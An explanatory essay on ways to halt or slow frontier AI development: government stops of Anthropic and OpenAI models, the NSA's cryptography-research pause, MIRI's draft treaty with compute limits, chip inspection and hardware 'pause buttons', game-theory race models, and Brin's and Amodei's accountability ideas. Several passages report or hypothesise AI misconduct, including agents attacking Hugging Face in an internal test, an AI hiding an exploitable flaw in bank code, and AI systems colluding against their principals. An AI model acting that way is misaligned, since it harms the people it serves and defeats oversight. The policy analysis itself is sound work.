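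A government can therefore stop one company within a day if it already has a law it can use. The order did not stop the rest of the industry, because it applied only to Anthropic's models. OpenAI continued to develop its own, and by July it was running cyberattack tests on an unreleased model more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol. For 18 days Anthropic was held back while its rivals carried on, the situation it had given as its reason for dropping its promise to pause. The suspension was too short to show how far a company would fall behind in a year, or how long its investors would tolerate the delay.

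### What continues when a release stops

The June order governed who could use the models. It is unclear whether Anthropic had to stop any training. Export controls restrict transfers, so American employees could in principle have kept working with the models and building their successors. Losing the help of foreign colleagues would have slowed them, because US AI companies employ many foreign researchers.

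The June order cut off customers but did not restrict American researchers. The 14-day wait that Anthropic adopted in the autumn does nearly the opposite, because it restricts the company's own research. Cutting off customers makes sense as a way to keep a hostile government from misusing a model, but it does little to keep models from building their own successors too quickly. It could even speed up research by freeing the chips that had been serving customers.

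The restriction on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 was milder: the model was released late and in tiers, with some users getting access before others. A tiered release gives a company time to find misuse among a small group of users before everyone has the model, and it is less disruptive than a complete shutdown. But it does not protect against incidents that start inside the company, such as the attack on Hugging Face, which involved GPT-5.6 Sol and began in one of OpenAI's own tests.

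Amodei's proposed law would close this gap because it also covers training and internal use. But officials would need far better information than they needed in June, because outsiders cannot easily tell whether a company is still training a model, whereas anyone can see whether it is still selling one.

### The request to pause cryptography research

The second stop concerned research inside the companies. Encryption protects messages and payments by relying on mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. RSA, one widely used system, depends on the difficulty of finding the prime factors of a very large number. Someone who found a fast way to do this could read private messages.

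In private talks that began in the summer, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the government that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the companies had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. This alarmed the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects the government's own.

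The New York Times, relying on unnamed sources, reported on December 3 that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic some weeks earlier to pause their cryptography research. A small team coordinating closely with the agency was to do any further work, according to Faisal's (2026) summary, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*. VandeHei also reports that the administration asked for a pause, but adds that it is unclear whether every company agreed. On December 8 the NSA disputed the reports and said it was not slowing AI, according to Barrett (2026), in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*. That statement could be true even if the NSA made the request, because a pause limited to one branch of mathematics would not slow AI much.

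In mid-November, OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, told researchers to stop using the company's AI on mathematical problems whose solutions might break cryptography, The Information reported in *OpenAI Tells Researchers to Steer Clear of Cryptography-Breaking Math*. Faisal writes that Chen warned a breakthrough could "melt the internet". Chen may have been responding to the NSA or acting on his own judgement.

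#### The joint statement of December 5

Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI published a joint statement two days after the Times report. Researchers at each company had been testing unreleased models when they independently discovered flaws in some of the cryptographic methods on which internet security relies. Both companies said these flaws had always been present in the underlying mathematics and did not immediately endanger the public. They had promptly reported the weaknesses to the government and consulted it on what to disclose.

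The companies had restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models, but they did not announce a pause. They would not publish their methods or say exactly when they had made the discoveries. They were also adding safeguards to stop their models, including those used only internally, from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. These safeguards would limit part of what the NSA was reportedly worried about, but the companies would decide for themselves how strict to make them.

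They also defended this kind of testing, arguing that finding a weakness early gives people time to replace the affected system. The US standards agency, NIST, has already published replacement standards, called "post-quantum" because they are designed to resist quantum computers. These standards use different mathematics and do not share the weaknesses. OpenAI and Anthropic plan to move their own systems to them by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than previously scheduled.

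#### Goldwasser's argument against slowing research

The companies cited Shafi Goldwasser, an MIT cryptographer who won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, welcomes closer coordination between the companies, security agencies and cryptographers. She thinks researchers should be careful about disclosing discoveries that threaten systems in use, but that governments should not slow the research. People trust a cryptographic system because many experts have tried to break it and failed. She also doubts that mathematical discoveries can be kept within one country or a few laboratories, so she thinks a pause would not stop adversaries from making them. She co-founded a company that sells encryption products.

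The discoveries support her second point. Two companies found weaknesses independently within months of each other, so a third laboratory, perhaps a Chinese one, might well do the same. If American researchers had stopped before finding anything, the NSA would have had less reason to hurry people onto the new standards.

Her argument is weaker once researchers know that a weakness exists, because defenders then know enough to switch. A working attack would give them a somewhat better idea of how urgent the switch is, but it would be far more useful to a thief. VandeHei reports that intelligence officials feared China might steal the companies' work and use it to make progress. Replacing the internet's encryption will take years, so there is a reasonable case for delaying work on practical attacks during that time while continuing research on the underlying mathematics.

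Her argument is also hard to extend from cryptography to AI development in general. Cryptographers who break a system can recommend a tested replacement, but researchers who find that a powerful model is misaligned may have no safe replacement, and the model could do harm while they look for one.

### Stops that the public cannot see

The two episodes were part of a larger pattern of regulation conducted in private. VandeHei writes that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models", and that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and sometimes slows their release. He compares this to "a secret regulatory regime", although he thinks the cooperation over encryption was sensible. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reports that members of Congress were attacking the administration's "ad-hoc" approach as early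 as August.

Some secrecy is necessary, because a published jailbreak or cryptographic weakness would help attackers. But the government could announce that it had stopped a model, name the legal power it had used and say what would end the stop without revealing the flaw. Without this information, outsiders cannot tell whether officials treat companies equally or whether a company has done as they asked, and competitors cannot expose violations. The companies have also refused to give exact dates for their discoveries, so outsiders cannot check how promptly they reported them.

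Secrecy can also cause alarm. On December 2 the NSA called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information. The same day, the NSA and two other federal bodies said in a joint statement that they had found no immediate and widespread threat. Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two statements, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found* (2026). Neither the agencies nor the companies named the affected systems. Without that information, people online made guesses, including that RSA was broken and that banks would be exposed within days or weeks, according to Johnson (2026) in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*. Two people familiar with the findings had told the Financial Times that they did not compromise RSA-2048, the version that protects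 most websites.

Officials have also limited who else can check the models. Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) reports that in September the White House asked the two companies to hold models back from British testers until it had made sure that American systems were secure. In November the Associated Press reported that staff at the Commerce Department's AI testing centre had been told to report informally to a White House office. PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026) explains that this raised doubts about the centre's independence. If the same officials decide which models to stop, supervise the testers and keep the results secret, the public cannot check their decisions.

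After the June order, Anthropic asked that the government be able to block unsafe releases, but through a legal process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", as quoted in EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic had an obvious interest in such a process because it had just lost its best products, but its rivals would also benefit, since any of them could face a similar order.

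### Why a narrow stop may be easier to keep

An AI company loses little by avoiding code-breaking, because none of its products depend on breaking encryption and its own systems rely on encryption to prevent theft. Chen's instruction did not require OpenAI to abandon a model or delay a release. A general pause, by contrast, would stop the research that each company expects to earn its income from.

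A narrow stop can also have a natural end. The case for holding back attacks on old encryption, for example, will be much weaker once most organisations have moved to the new standards. Nobody has a comparable test for when it would be safe to resume AI development as a whole. But even a narrow stop can drag on, as the US pause on gain-of-function research did.

Stops like these are also easier politically, because fear of China, the main objection to slowing AI development, was in both cases a reason to stop. The administration had dismissed calls to regulate AI, but it was willing to interrupt two leading American companies when it thought China might obtain their models or findings. It may be less willing to act if the danger is that a model escapes its developer's control.

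A ban on cryptography research alone would delay attacks but wouldn't keep models from getting better at breaking codes. That ability comes largely from general skill at mathematics, which companies keep trying to improve, so a company could obey the ban for a year and still end up with a model far better at codebreaking. Compliance would also be hard to check, because a researcher can study the same mathematics for other reasons.

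No one yet knows whether companies will keep even a narrow promise of this kind. The only confirmed stop lasted 18 days and was made under a legal order that Anthropic could hardly ignore. The NSA disputes the reports of its request, and no public record shows who complied. Both cases involved American companies that had reasons to stay on good terms with the US government. Neither an export order nor a private request from an American agency can bind companies in China.

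## A worldwide moratorium enforced by treaty

American orders and requests cannot bind Chinese companies, but a treaty signed by China could. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is the fullest draft of such a treaty, written by Scher, Abecassis and two colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded. It describes how governments could carry out the open-ended ban on superintelligence that researchers and public figures called for in October 2025. Scher and colleagues accept that no government is ready to sign it and offer it as a long-term goal.

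### Who signs and who decides

The United States and China would sign first, because most frontier development takes place there. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause without China would gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up. A pause by both countries would probably gain a couple of years before a developer elsewhere caught up, so the two would then persuade or press every other country to join. Members could buy AI chips and run them under supervision, but would normally refuse to sell them to non-members.

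The two founders would form an Executive Council, which could admit other members. The council would act only by consensus, and any member could veto decisions of the technical body that ran the system day to day. Other countries could suggest changes to the treaty, but only the council could adopt them.

Taiwan poses a special difficulty, because it makes most of the world's AI chips and China does not recognise it as a state. Taiwan already lets international inspectors into its nuclear facilities without being a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the paper suggests a similar arrangement for chips.

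### The limits on computing power

The draft limits how many computing operations anyone may use to train a model. The table shows how quickly Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, would reach each limit when running at half its top speed.

| Operations | Rule above this number | 16 H100 chips | 100,000 H100 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 | Inspectors must approve the training run in advance | 7 days | Under 2 minutes |
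| 10^23 | Nobody may carry out further training on an existing model | 10 weeks | 17 minutes |
| 10^24 | Nobody may train a new model | 2 years | 3 hours |

The highest limit is well below the amount of computation leading developers already use. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about three times the limit to train its V3 model, and California's definition of a frontier developer starts at 100 times the limit. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 existing models had exceeded it. The treaty would let people keep using these models but ban training new ones on that scale.

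The proposed limit is low because nobody knows how much computation makes a model dangerous. The proposal uses computation as a stand-in for a model's abilities, as the Future of Life Institute did in 2023. It describes its figures as guesses that need more study.

The treaty would also require governments to bring every group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s into declared data centres that inspectors can visit, within 120 days. Large data centres could stay where they are and remain privately owned. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few individuals.

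### Why the draft also restricts research

A limit on computation gets weaker as training methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite 2024 research finding that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, after a little over four years, 10^22 operations would be enough to match a model trained at the 10^24 limit. Sixteen chips could do that training in a week without anyone having to approve it.

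Progress may now be faster than that. OpenAI's pretraining loss has recently been improving more quickly, although extra computing power may explain part of the acceleration. A single invention can also make a large difference. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, saved as much computation as about two years of ordinary progress.

The draft would therefore ban research that makes general-purpose models much more capable or much cheaper to train. It would also ban work on better AI chips and on ways to train powerful models outside monitored data centres. Governments would have to stop people from funding, publishing or teaching the banned research. Research on specific uses, such as medical diagnosis, could continue. The authors say they are "not excited" about restricting research but see no other way to keep the limits effective.

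To enforce the ban, American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in high-risk organisations. The authors think this is feasible because the leading AI companies employ only about 5,000 technical researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical.

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) identifies three facts that affect how restrictions on research could be verified: researchers need computing power to test their ideas, few people can advance the frontier, and AI will probably take over much of the work. The third could undermine verification, because officials who tracked every leading researcher could still miss research done by AI agents in a data centre. They would therefore have to rely more on monitoring the chips.

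### Checking compliance, from the factory to the training run

Inspectors would follow AI chips from production to use:

1. **Production.** Inspectors track chips from the moment factories make them. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes about 90 percent of the most advanced processors, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print their finest patterns. A factory that inspectors cannot monitor has to stop making AI chips.
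2. **Shipping and ownership.** In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) propose giving each chip a unique identifier and recording every change of owner in a central register. Under MIRI's draft, governments also give 14 days' notice before anyone moves AI chips. They have to find the chips that people already own, using sales records, electricity use and tips from insiders.
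3. **Data centres.** Inspectors and tamper-proof cameras watch the declared sites. Measurements of electricity, heat and network traffic help to show whether chips are training a model or only running one, because training requires much faster connections between chips.
4. **Training runs.** Before a run above 10^22 operations, inspectors receive the code, the data and an estimate of the computation. American and Chinese inspectors must both approve in writing. They can ask for copies of the unfinished model and rerun some of the work to check that the developer described it honestly.
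5. **Suspicious sites.** The council can call for a "challenge inspection" of a place that nobody has declared. The country concerned must let inspectors in within 24 hours, but has to accept no more than 20 such inspections a year.

*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) grades many of the necessary tools by how ready they were in mid-2025.

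| No technical obstacle | Needs significant work | No working prototype |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking chip shipments | Moving chips into declared data centres | Chips that report their own location |
| Inspecting data centres | Inspecting chip factories | Chips that enforce limits themselves |
| Setting a limit on computation | Deciding which data centres to monitor | Reliable monitoring by software |
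| Keeping track of key researchers | Defining and banning dangerous research | Monitoring of consumer computers |

Governments could begin with human inspectors and existing methods, at least at large data centres. Inspections would be intrusive, and most of the tools that would make them less so do not exist. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that chips secure enough for remote monitoring would take two to five years to develop, and they knew of no significant progress in the year after it appeared.

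#### Chips that enforce the limits themselves

Al Ramiah and colleagues want to build a "pause button" into the hardware. In one version, each chip has a licence for a fixed number of operations and stops when they run out. A regulator could halt training by refusing to renew licences, even for chips without an internet connection. Manufacturers could add this to existing chips within about a year by updating their built-in software, but a skilled attacker might be able to remove it or forge a licence.

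A stronger version seals each chip in a tamper-proof case with a second processor that monitors everything the chip does. This processor issues a receipt for each piece of work, and inspectors add up the receipts to learn how much computation went into a finished model. The design needs several more years of research.

A developer could get around a limit on individual chips by splitting one large training run into many small ones. Another proposal would slow the connections between chips so that nobody can combine thousands of them. But in January 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind trained a model across separate groups of chips with about a hundredth of the usual bandwidth and got similar results. MIRI's draft would ban further research of this kind, but the existing results are already public. Inspectors would need to add up the computation across many sites, which is much harder than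 watching a few very large ones.

Barnett and colleagues describe a simpler alternative, a halt to the production of new AI chips. Governments could use satellite images and electricity consumption to check whether the few dozen advanced factories were running, without looking at anyone's code. A halt would do little about existing chips, so it would work best if it came early. When Barnett and colleagues wrote, they expected the world's supply of AI computing power to grow tenfold in two years.

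### What happens to violators

A country that suspects another of cheating would first ask it for an explanation, which the other would have to give within five days. If the council found a violation, it could demand more monitoring, require the violator to give up chips or call for sanctions.

As a last resort, any member could take "Protective Actions" against a country that was trying to build superintelligence, whether or not that country had signed. These would include cyberattacks, seizing chips and military strikes on data centres. The attacker would have to explain its reasons publicly and say what would make it stop, and it could not take any territory. Other members would promise not to retaliate.

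A treaty would thus include the airstrikes that Yudkowsky suggested in 2023. Scher and colleagues think stating the threat openly makes it a better deterrent and allows the treaty to limit how countries use force. However, a country outside the treaty would not have promised to refrain from retaliating. If it had nuclear weapons, an attack on its data centres could start the kind of war that arms control is meant to prevent.

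A member could leave with 12 months' notice, but it would first have to hand over or disable its larger groups of chips and its chip-making equipment. The paper admits that such rules are hard to enforce. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and tested a nuclear weapon despite the threat of sanctions. The United States or China would be far harder to punish.

### When a pause serves a country's own interest

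Many critics think that no such treaty could last because each country would gain by breaking it. Roussel and colleagues tested this claim in May 2026 with a model of two countries that each choose to race towards superintelligence or pause. A country that races moves faster, but if it wins, there is a 15 percent chance that it loses control of what it has built. A country that pauses may still build superintelligence later, without that risk. The model has five parameters:

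- **The capability gap (Δ)** is how far one country is ahead.
- **Technological uncertainty (σ)** determines how much chance affects the race. When it is high, a lead or extra speed matters less.
- **The safety level (*s*)** is the chance that the winner stays in control. It is 1 for a country that pauses and 0.85 for one that races.
- **The winner's advantage (*W*)** runs from 0 to 1. A country that wins safely gets a payoff of 1, and one that loses to a safe winner gets 1 − *W*.
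- **The cost of losing control (*C*)** falls on both countries, whichever one caused the disaster. Each then gets −*C*.

If the other country pauses, pausing is at least as good as racing when

*C* ≥ [*W* / (1 − *s*)] × [1 − e^(−(1 − *s*)/σ)] × *q* − 1,

where *q* is the other country's chance of winning if both pause. Suppose that the two countries are equally capable, so *q* is one half, and that the winner takes everything (*W* = 1). With σ at 0.1, a mutual pause is stable once *C* reaches about 1.59. In other words, each government must think that a catastrophe is at least 1.59 times as far below a safe defeat as victory is above it.

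If both countries pause, each has an even chance of winning safely and expects a payoff of 0.50. A country that races while the other pauses raises its chance of winning to 82 percent, and its expected payoff is 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15*C*). The table compares a cost below the threshold with one above it.

| Expected payoff to a country | *C* = 1 | *C* = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| It races and the other pauses | 0.57 | 0.33 |
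| Both race | 0.28 | −0.03 |
| It pauses and the other races | 0.06 | −0.19 |

When *C* is 1, each country does better by racing, whatever the other does, as in the prisoner's dilemma between two developers. When *C* is 3, neither country gains by breaking a mutual pause, but each should still race if it expects the other to. Inspections could then help both countries pause by giving each evidence that the other has stopped. A country would pause while the other raced only if *C* were above about 8.9.

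A capability gap gives the country that is behind a stronger temptation to cheat. If the leader has a 73 percent chance of winning when both pause, it should keep to a mutual pause once *C* is above about 0.4, but the follower should do so only once *C* is above about 2.8. China, which is behind, would therefore have to fear a loss of control considerably more than the United States does to keep to the pause. A smaller prize for winning would help both cooperate. With *W* at 0.7 and equal capabilities, the threshold for *C* falls from 1.59 to about 0.8.

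The model shows that racing is not always in a country's interest, but not which case applies in the real world. The result depends heavily on the 15 percent risk, which Roussel and colleagues base on surveys of AI researchers. If racing gave the same boost in speed but carried only a 5 percent risk, *C* would have to be nearly 7 for a mutual pause between equals to last. The model also assumes that a pause removes all of the risk and that each country chooses only once.

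The paper argues that governments increasingly fear losing control of AI. It cites expert statements, opinion polls, new public institutes for AI safety, and an executive order that President Biden signed in 2023. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. Public concern has grown, but it is weak evidence of what the two governments would give up.

### Could a country cheat in secret?

Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could easily find a data centre with 100,000 chips and could probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and think finding one with fewer than 100 might be quite difficult.

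A hidden group of 1,000 H100s could exceed the treaty's highest limit in about 12 days, but it would need more than three years to reach the 10^26 operations in California's definition. Small secret projects are therefore a serious danger mainly if training methods keep improving. This makes the treaty heavily dependent on its ban on research, which is the hardest part to verify.

The treaty would use reports from insiders to fill some of the gaps. Members would protect people who reported violations and offer them and their families asylum. A secret project would need skilled staff, some of whom might fear superintelligence. Whistleblowing is more likely to work in a company or university than in a military laboratory, where a government can isolate its employees.

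The rules for challenge inspections have an obvious weakness, because the council must approve each one by consensus. While the United States and China are its only members, either could block an inspection of its own territory. A refusal would look suspicious, and both countries would still have spies and satellites. But a country that relied on secret intelligence might struggle to convince others of a violation before it imposed sanctions or used force.

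A country that discovers cheating still needs time to respond. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a leader and a follower that starts six months behind. If the leader stops at the outset, the follower needs about 12 months to catch up, because it can no longer learn as much from the leader's advances. But chips keep accumulating during a pause, so a follower that started cheating after two years would need less than six months.

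As that time shrinks, the countries need more monitoring to deter cheating, until the monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth to them. In Gan's example, this happens after about 19 months. If monitoring costs half as much, the agreement can last nearly 32 months, and if it costs twice as much, the agreement is not worth starting. These figures come from an illustrative scenario in which computing power doubles every six months, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than the exact durations.

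MIRI's draft treaty would slow a cheater's progress by banning research on better methods and letting the council limit chip production. Destroying existing chips and the factories that make them would slow a cheater much more, since rebuilding might then take a decade or longer. Scher and colleagues decided against this because it would also end the safe use of existing AI.

### Who would control the enforcers?

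The treaty would give a small number of officials great power over a general-purpose technology. The technical body would decide which methods developers could use in large training runs and which research was legal. Its director could change the limits immediately, although a change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. Governments would keep records of where AI researchers worked and punish those who did forbidden research. A repressive government could use these powers against its critics.

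Scher and colleagues acknowledge the danger but think the alternative is worse. They argue that if a company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, one to ten people might control the most powerful technology in history. They also note that democracies already accept close supervision of some industries. American regulators, for example, station two inspectors at every commercial nuclear power plant. Scher and colleagues would try to prevent abuse by keeping the officials' powers narrow and their work open to scrutiny.

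Their comparison is persuasive if the only alternative is an unchecked race, but less so if companies, courts and independent inspectors could restrain one another without a single authority deciding what everyone may build.

The draft uses the rivalry between the United States and China as a safeguard. American and Chinese inspectors must both approve a large training run, the technical body must share all its information with both governments, and each government checks compliance independently. These rules protect the two countries from each other but do much less to protect their citizens, or smaller countries, from decisions that both governments support. The council is also supposed to review military strikes, but because it needs consensus, it could not condemn an American or Chinese strike without the attacker's vote.

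A wider council would make it harder for two governments to use the treaty for their own purposes. But if it kept the consensus rule, more countries could also block an inspection. Majority voting would solve that problem, but neither the United States nor China is likely to let other countries outvote it on a matter of national security.

### What people would give up, and for how long

Existing AI systems would remain available under the halt, and the technical body could exempt work on medical technology or self-driving cars from the limits. But general-purpose models would stop improving, and any new ones would be trained with less computation than many already in use. The halt's proponents also expect costs to industry and financial markets, and they accept that the United States would lose its lead.

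They do not estimate the value of what people would lose. They argue that even a 10 percent chance of human extinction is unacceptable, since regulators of nuclear power and other industries take strict precautions against risks hundreds of times less likely. That comparison will not persuade someone who thinks the chance is far lower.

Scher and colleagues think that five years might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough, because nobody knows how hard alignment is. Some AI companies hope to speed up alignment research by having AI systems do it. Scher and colleagues reply that early systems may not be able to solve alignment, and that more capable ones would be dangerous to build before it is solved.

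The draft has no end date. The proposal suggests that restrictions could end once alignment researchers have had years of success and agree that their methods would work on superintelligence. It also calls for strong protection against misuse and a single, globally monitored project to carry on the work. It leaves the details open, and the council would have to agree that the conditions had been met. A country that benefited from the halt could therefore prolong it.

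Past treaties offer little guidance on how to end a moratorium. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) examined nine agreements on weapons and the environment and found that none specified conditions for ending the whole treaty. He recommends a fixed initial period, during which a new organisation would work out what developers must show before the limits rise. This would set a date for reviewing the halt, but developers who expected the halt to end might use the time to prepare for a sudden burst of training.

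Finke would also let members leave with four months' notice instead of 12. He reasons that the fastest-built frontier data centre so far took about four months, so a country that saw an outsider building one could still respond in time. A short notice period may make governments more willing to sign, but it gives the other members less time to react when one leaves.

### Why not wait for clearer warning signs?

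Scher and colleagues argue that governments should not wait to act until AI is plainly dangerous, because nobody can reliably predict when a model will gain a dangerous ability, and the first clear sign might come too late. While they waited, chips would continue to spread, and governments might build secret data centres once they understood what was at stake.

The strongest reason supporters of a moratorium give for acting early is that waiting makes a halt harder to enforce. If no dangerous model exists, inspectors only have to prevent new training. Once one exists, they also have to control how people use it, and a data centre running it to help design the next model may look much like one running it to answer customers' questions.

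When MIRI drafted its treaty, it thought that existing models could not obviously do much to bring superintelligence closer. That assumption is no longer safe, given how much of Anthropic's code Claude now writes and what OpenAI's agents did to Hugging Face. A treaty signed now would probably need strict rules on using existing models for AI research, which MIRI's draft barely covers. This supports MIRI's warning about delay, but also means that its plan needs revision.

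An advantage of waiting is that visible danger may persuade governments to accept limits they would otherwise refuse. The proposed response is to build up to the treaty in stages. The United States and China would first share information about their chips and set up secure lines of communication, then warn each other before major training runs, and only later agree on limits. Their planned hotline would fit the early stages. Before agreeing to stop anything, governments could also begin recording where AI chips are and testing ways to inspect data centres.

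## Two proposals for making rivals hold each other accountable

A treaty like MIRI's would let a small group of officials decide what everyone else may build. David Brin, a science fiction novelist with a doctorate in physics, thinks no moratorium on AI would work. He proposes having AI systems police one another instead. Dario Amodei also relies on rivalry, but between companies. He thinks that a visibly careful developer attracts good staff and customers, and that its competitors then copy it.

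### Brin's reading of history

Brin argues that moral codes have rarely restrained powerful people. In *Science as the ultimate accountability process*, Brin (2025) writes that for 6,000 years elites preached and passed laws against lying and predation, then became the worst liars themselves. He thinks competition with people of similar strength did restrain them. In WIRED's *Give Every AI a Soul—or Else*, he says this happens in markets, science, democracy, sports and courts, where anyone who might cheat faces an opponent with the skill and the motive to find out. Brin calls this reciprocal accountability. He admits that it has always worked imperfectly, but describes it as the only method that ever "tamed human predators" (Brin, 2026).

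That claim is too strong. Feudal lords were also rivals of similar power, and their wars often harmed each other's peasants. Courts and markets do better because they have rules and someone to enforce them. Brin partly accepts this. In an April 2023 interview with Jacobs, an engineering company, he called sport the arena that best shows how the method works, because "tight regulation" keeps cheating to a minimum. His examples are good evidence that rivalry works under enforced rules, but weaker evidence for his hope that it could still work after AI systems become too capable for any human to referee.

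### Why Brin thinks a moratorium is futile

Brin accepts that the halt to DNA experiments before Asilomar worked, but he expects the most dangerous AI developers to ignore a similar request. He quotes the Caltech computer scientist Yaser Abu-Mostafa: "Good guys will obey rules … The bad guys will not." In the book excerpt published in Metro Silicon Valley, he adds that people who expect trillions in profits, or hope to become the founding masters of a new world, will never agree to stop. He worries most about a dozen Wall Street trading firms, which he believes pay for the most dangerous secret research. He told Jacobs that these firms build their trading programs to be insatiable, amoral and secretive.

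Brin also doubts that rules written during a pause would work, because governments need public attention and broad agreement before they can act, and some country or company can always gain by opting out. He expects rules built into the AI systems themselves to fail too. In Isaac Asimov's fiction, robots must obey laws against harming people. Brin, who wrote a novel that continues Asimov's *Foundation* series, thinks that very intelligent beings bound by such laws would become lawyers and interpret them however they liked.

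Brin offers no evidence that the trading firms' systems are near the frontier, and a secret laboratory would struggle to hide the tens of thousands of chips it would need to train a frontier model quickly. His complaint that calls for a moratorium lack a practical agenda was a reasonable criticism of the 2023 letter, but it does not apply to MIRI's draft treaty. His point about opting out is harder to answer, because a country that expects to win the race may refuse to sign. But his own scheme has the same weakness, since the owner of an AI system could refuse to register it.

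### How AI systems would police one another

According to Brin, most people expect one of three futures. A few companies and governments will own all the powerful AI systems, or the systems will copy themselves and spread everywhere, or they will merge into one. He compares these outcomes to feudalism, chaos and despotism. He wants AI systems to become separate individuals of roughly equal strength, so that each has rivals and people can tell which one did what. His scheme would work as follows:

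1. **Registration.** Each highly capable AI system has a registered name and a "Soul Kernel", a core that stays in one known piece of hardware. The rest of the system can run anywhere. Brin prefers hardware to a purely digital record because a cleverer AI system might learn to forge the record.
2. **Vouching.** A weaker system does not need its own kernel, but a registered system has to vouch for it.
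3. **Checking identity.** Customers, companies and other AI systems contact the kernel to confirm whom they are dealing with. They refuse to do business with a system that fails the check.
4. **Exposing misconduct.** The systems watch one another and report bad behaviour, including kinds that nobody thought to forbid in advance.
5. **Rewards.** A system that helps to stop something harmful gets more memory, processing power or access to physical resources. Brin also suggests electricity in *Is AI Like the Internet, or Something Stranger?*, by Brin, Hanson, Godwin and others.
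6. **Penalties.** A system found guilty can lose its kernel. It must then find another trusted host or offer a better version of itself, or else nobody will deal with it.

Brin (2026) adds in *ChatGPT attempts to summarize and review my new book 'ailien minds!'* that the scheme can work only if it copies nature's methods of "individuation and selective reproduction". Presumably, developers would base new systems on those with good records and let the others die out.

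The main attraction is that the inspectors would improve along with the systems they inspect. If AI development speeds up, human officials may be unable to follow what the most capable systems are doing, but other AI systems might be able to. Brin wants the scheme to keep working even after companies and governments have lost control.

Refusing to do business could also spread faster than a law. Web browsers already warn people away from sites that cannot prove their identity, and this did not require a treaty. But refusal has little effect on a system that has no customers, such as one that a company is testing internally or uses only for its own research. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test.

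The rewards could also undermine Brin's scheme, which needs rivals of similar strength, because every successful report would make the informer stronger. A system that exposed many others might gain enough computing power to dominate the rest. A cap on rewards would reduce this danger, but someone would have to enforce it.

### The comparison with lawyers

Brin often describes lawyers as "hyper-intelligent predatory beings" that people already live among. Someone facing a clever lawyer in court can hire another lawyer instead of having to become equally clever. The second lawyer knows the same tricks and can advance her own career by exposing the first.

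Brin thinks AI systems lack this separate interest. He told Jacobs that asking one chatbot to check another is not enough, because a checker with no sense of itself as an individual has no motive to defend anyone. He imagines rewarding a system that uncovers a plot against humanity with a huge amount of supercomputer time, which it would happily use to look for more plots.

A rival AI system can protect people from a problem they could not have found themselves. Suppose an AI system writes a million lines of software for a bank and hides a flaw in them that would let it steal money. The bank's engineers would probably never find it, so the bank offers a rival system extra computing time for each serious flaw it can prove. The rival finds the faulty line and demonstrates the theft on a test account. The engineers then have to check only that line and the demonstration, instead of searching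 the whole program.

The comparison is less reassuring when the accused system disputes the charge, because lawyers argue before a judge who can usually follow them. If both systems' arguments are too complicated for the engineers, the bank may believe the more persuasive one, but training can make a model more persuasive without making it more accurate. Brin refuses to design a court for AI systems, saying that he knows his limitations. Such a court would need a way to punish false accusations, since rewarding accusations would encourage them.

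Opposing lawyers also share some interests. Both may earn more from a long dispute than a short one, at their clients' expense. Two AI systems might likewise gain more by cooperating against the people who hired them.

### Amodei's race to the top

Amodei claims that a careful company can make the whole industry safer. It can publish safety techniques that others adopt and detailed analyses of risk that help the public oversee the industry. Its responsible practices can also attract talented people, which encourages competitors to match those practices. He says that a race to the top does not mean rushing to build safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI.

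Amodei's main example is recruitment. Many people have joined Anthropic because of one of its responsible practices, and he asks such candidates to explain this to the companies they turned down. He says that once a few have done so, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. Like Brin, he invokes the economist Adam Smith, comparing these pressures to the "invisible hand" by which buyers and sellers who pursue their own interests can benefit everyone.

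Amodei has an obvious interest in telling this story, and he gives no figures. But some other evidence supports it. Eleven companies adopted frontier safety frameworks after Anthropic did, and soon after Anthropic promised to use embedded evaluators, Sam Altman said OpenAI would too. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, even the pseudonymous CA23 (2026), a severe critic of the company, grants that Anthropic has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices.

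Influence of this kind can also lower standards, as Williams and Freund feared it would when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause.

Amodei admits that his strategy involves "a real tension". A leading company has more influence over its competitors, but "being ahead also accelerates the field". In November 2026, ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* reported a group's finding that Anthropic was developing AI twice as fast as the year before. If competitors speed up to keep pace, the strategy works only if the better practices Anthropic spreads make up for the lost time.

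### Punishing misconduct and rewarding good conduct

| | Brin | Amodei |
|---|---|---|
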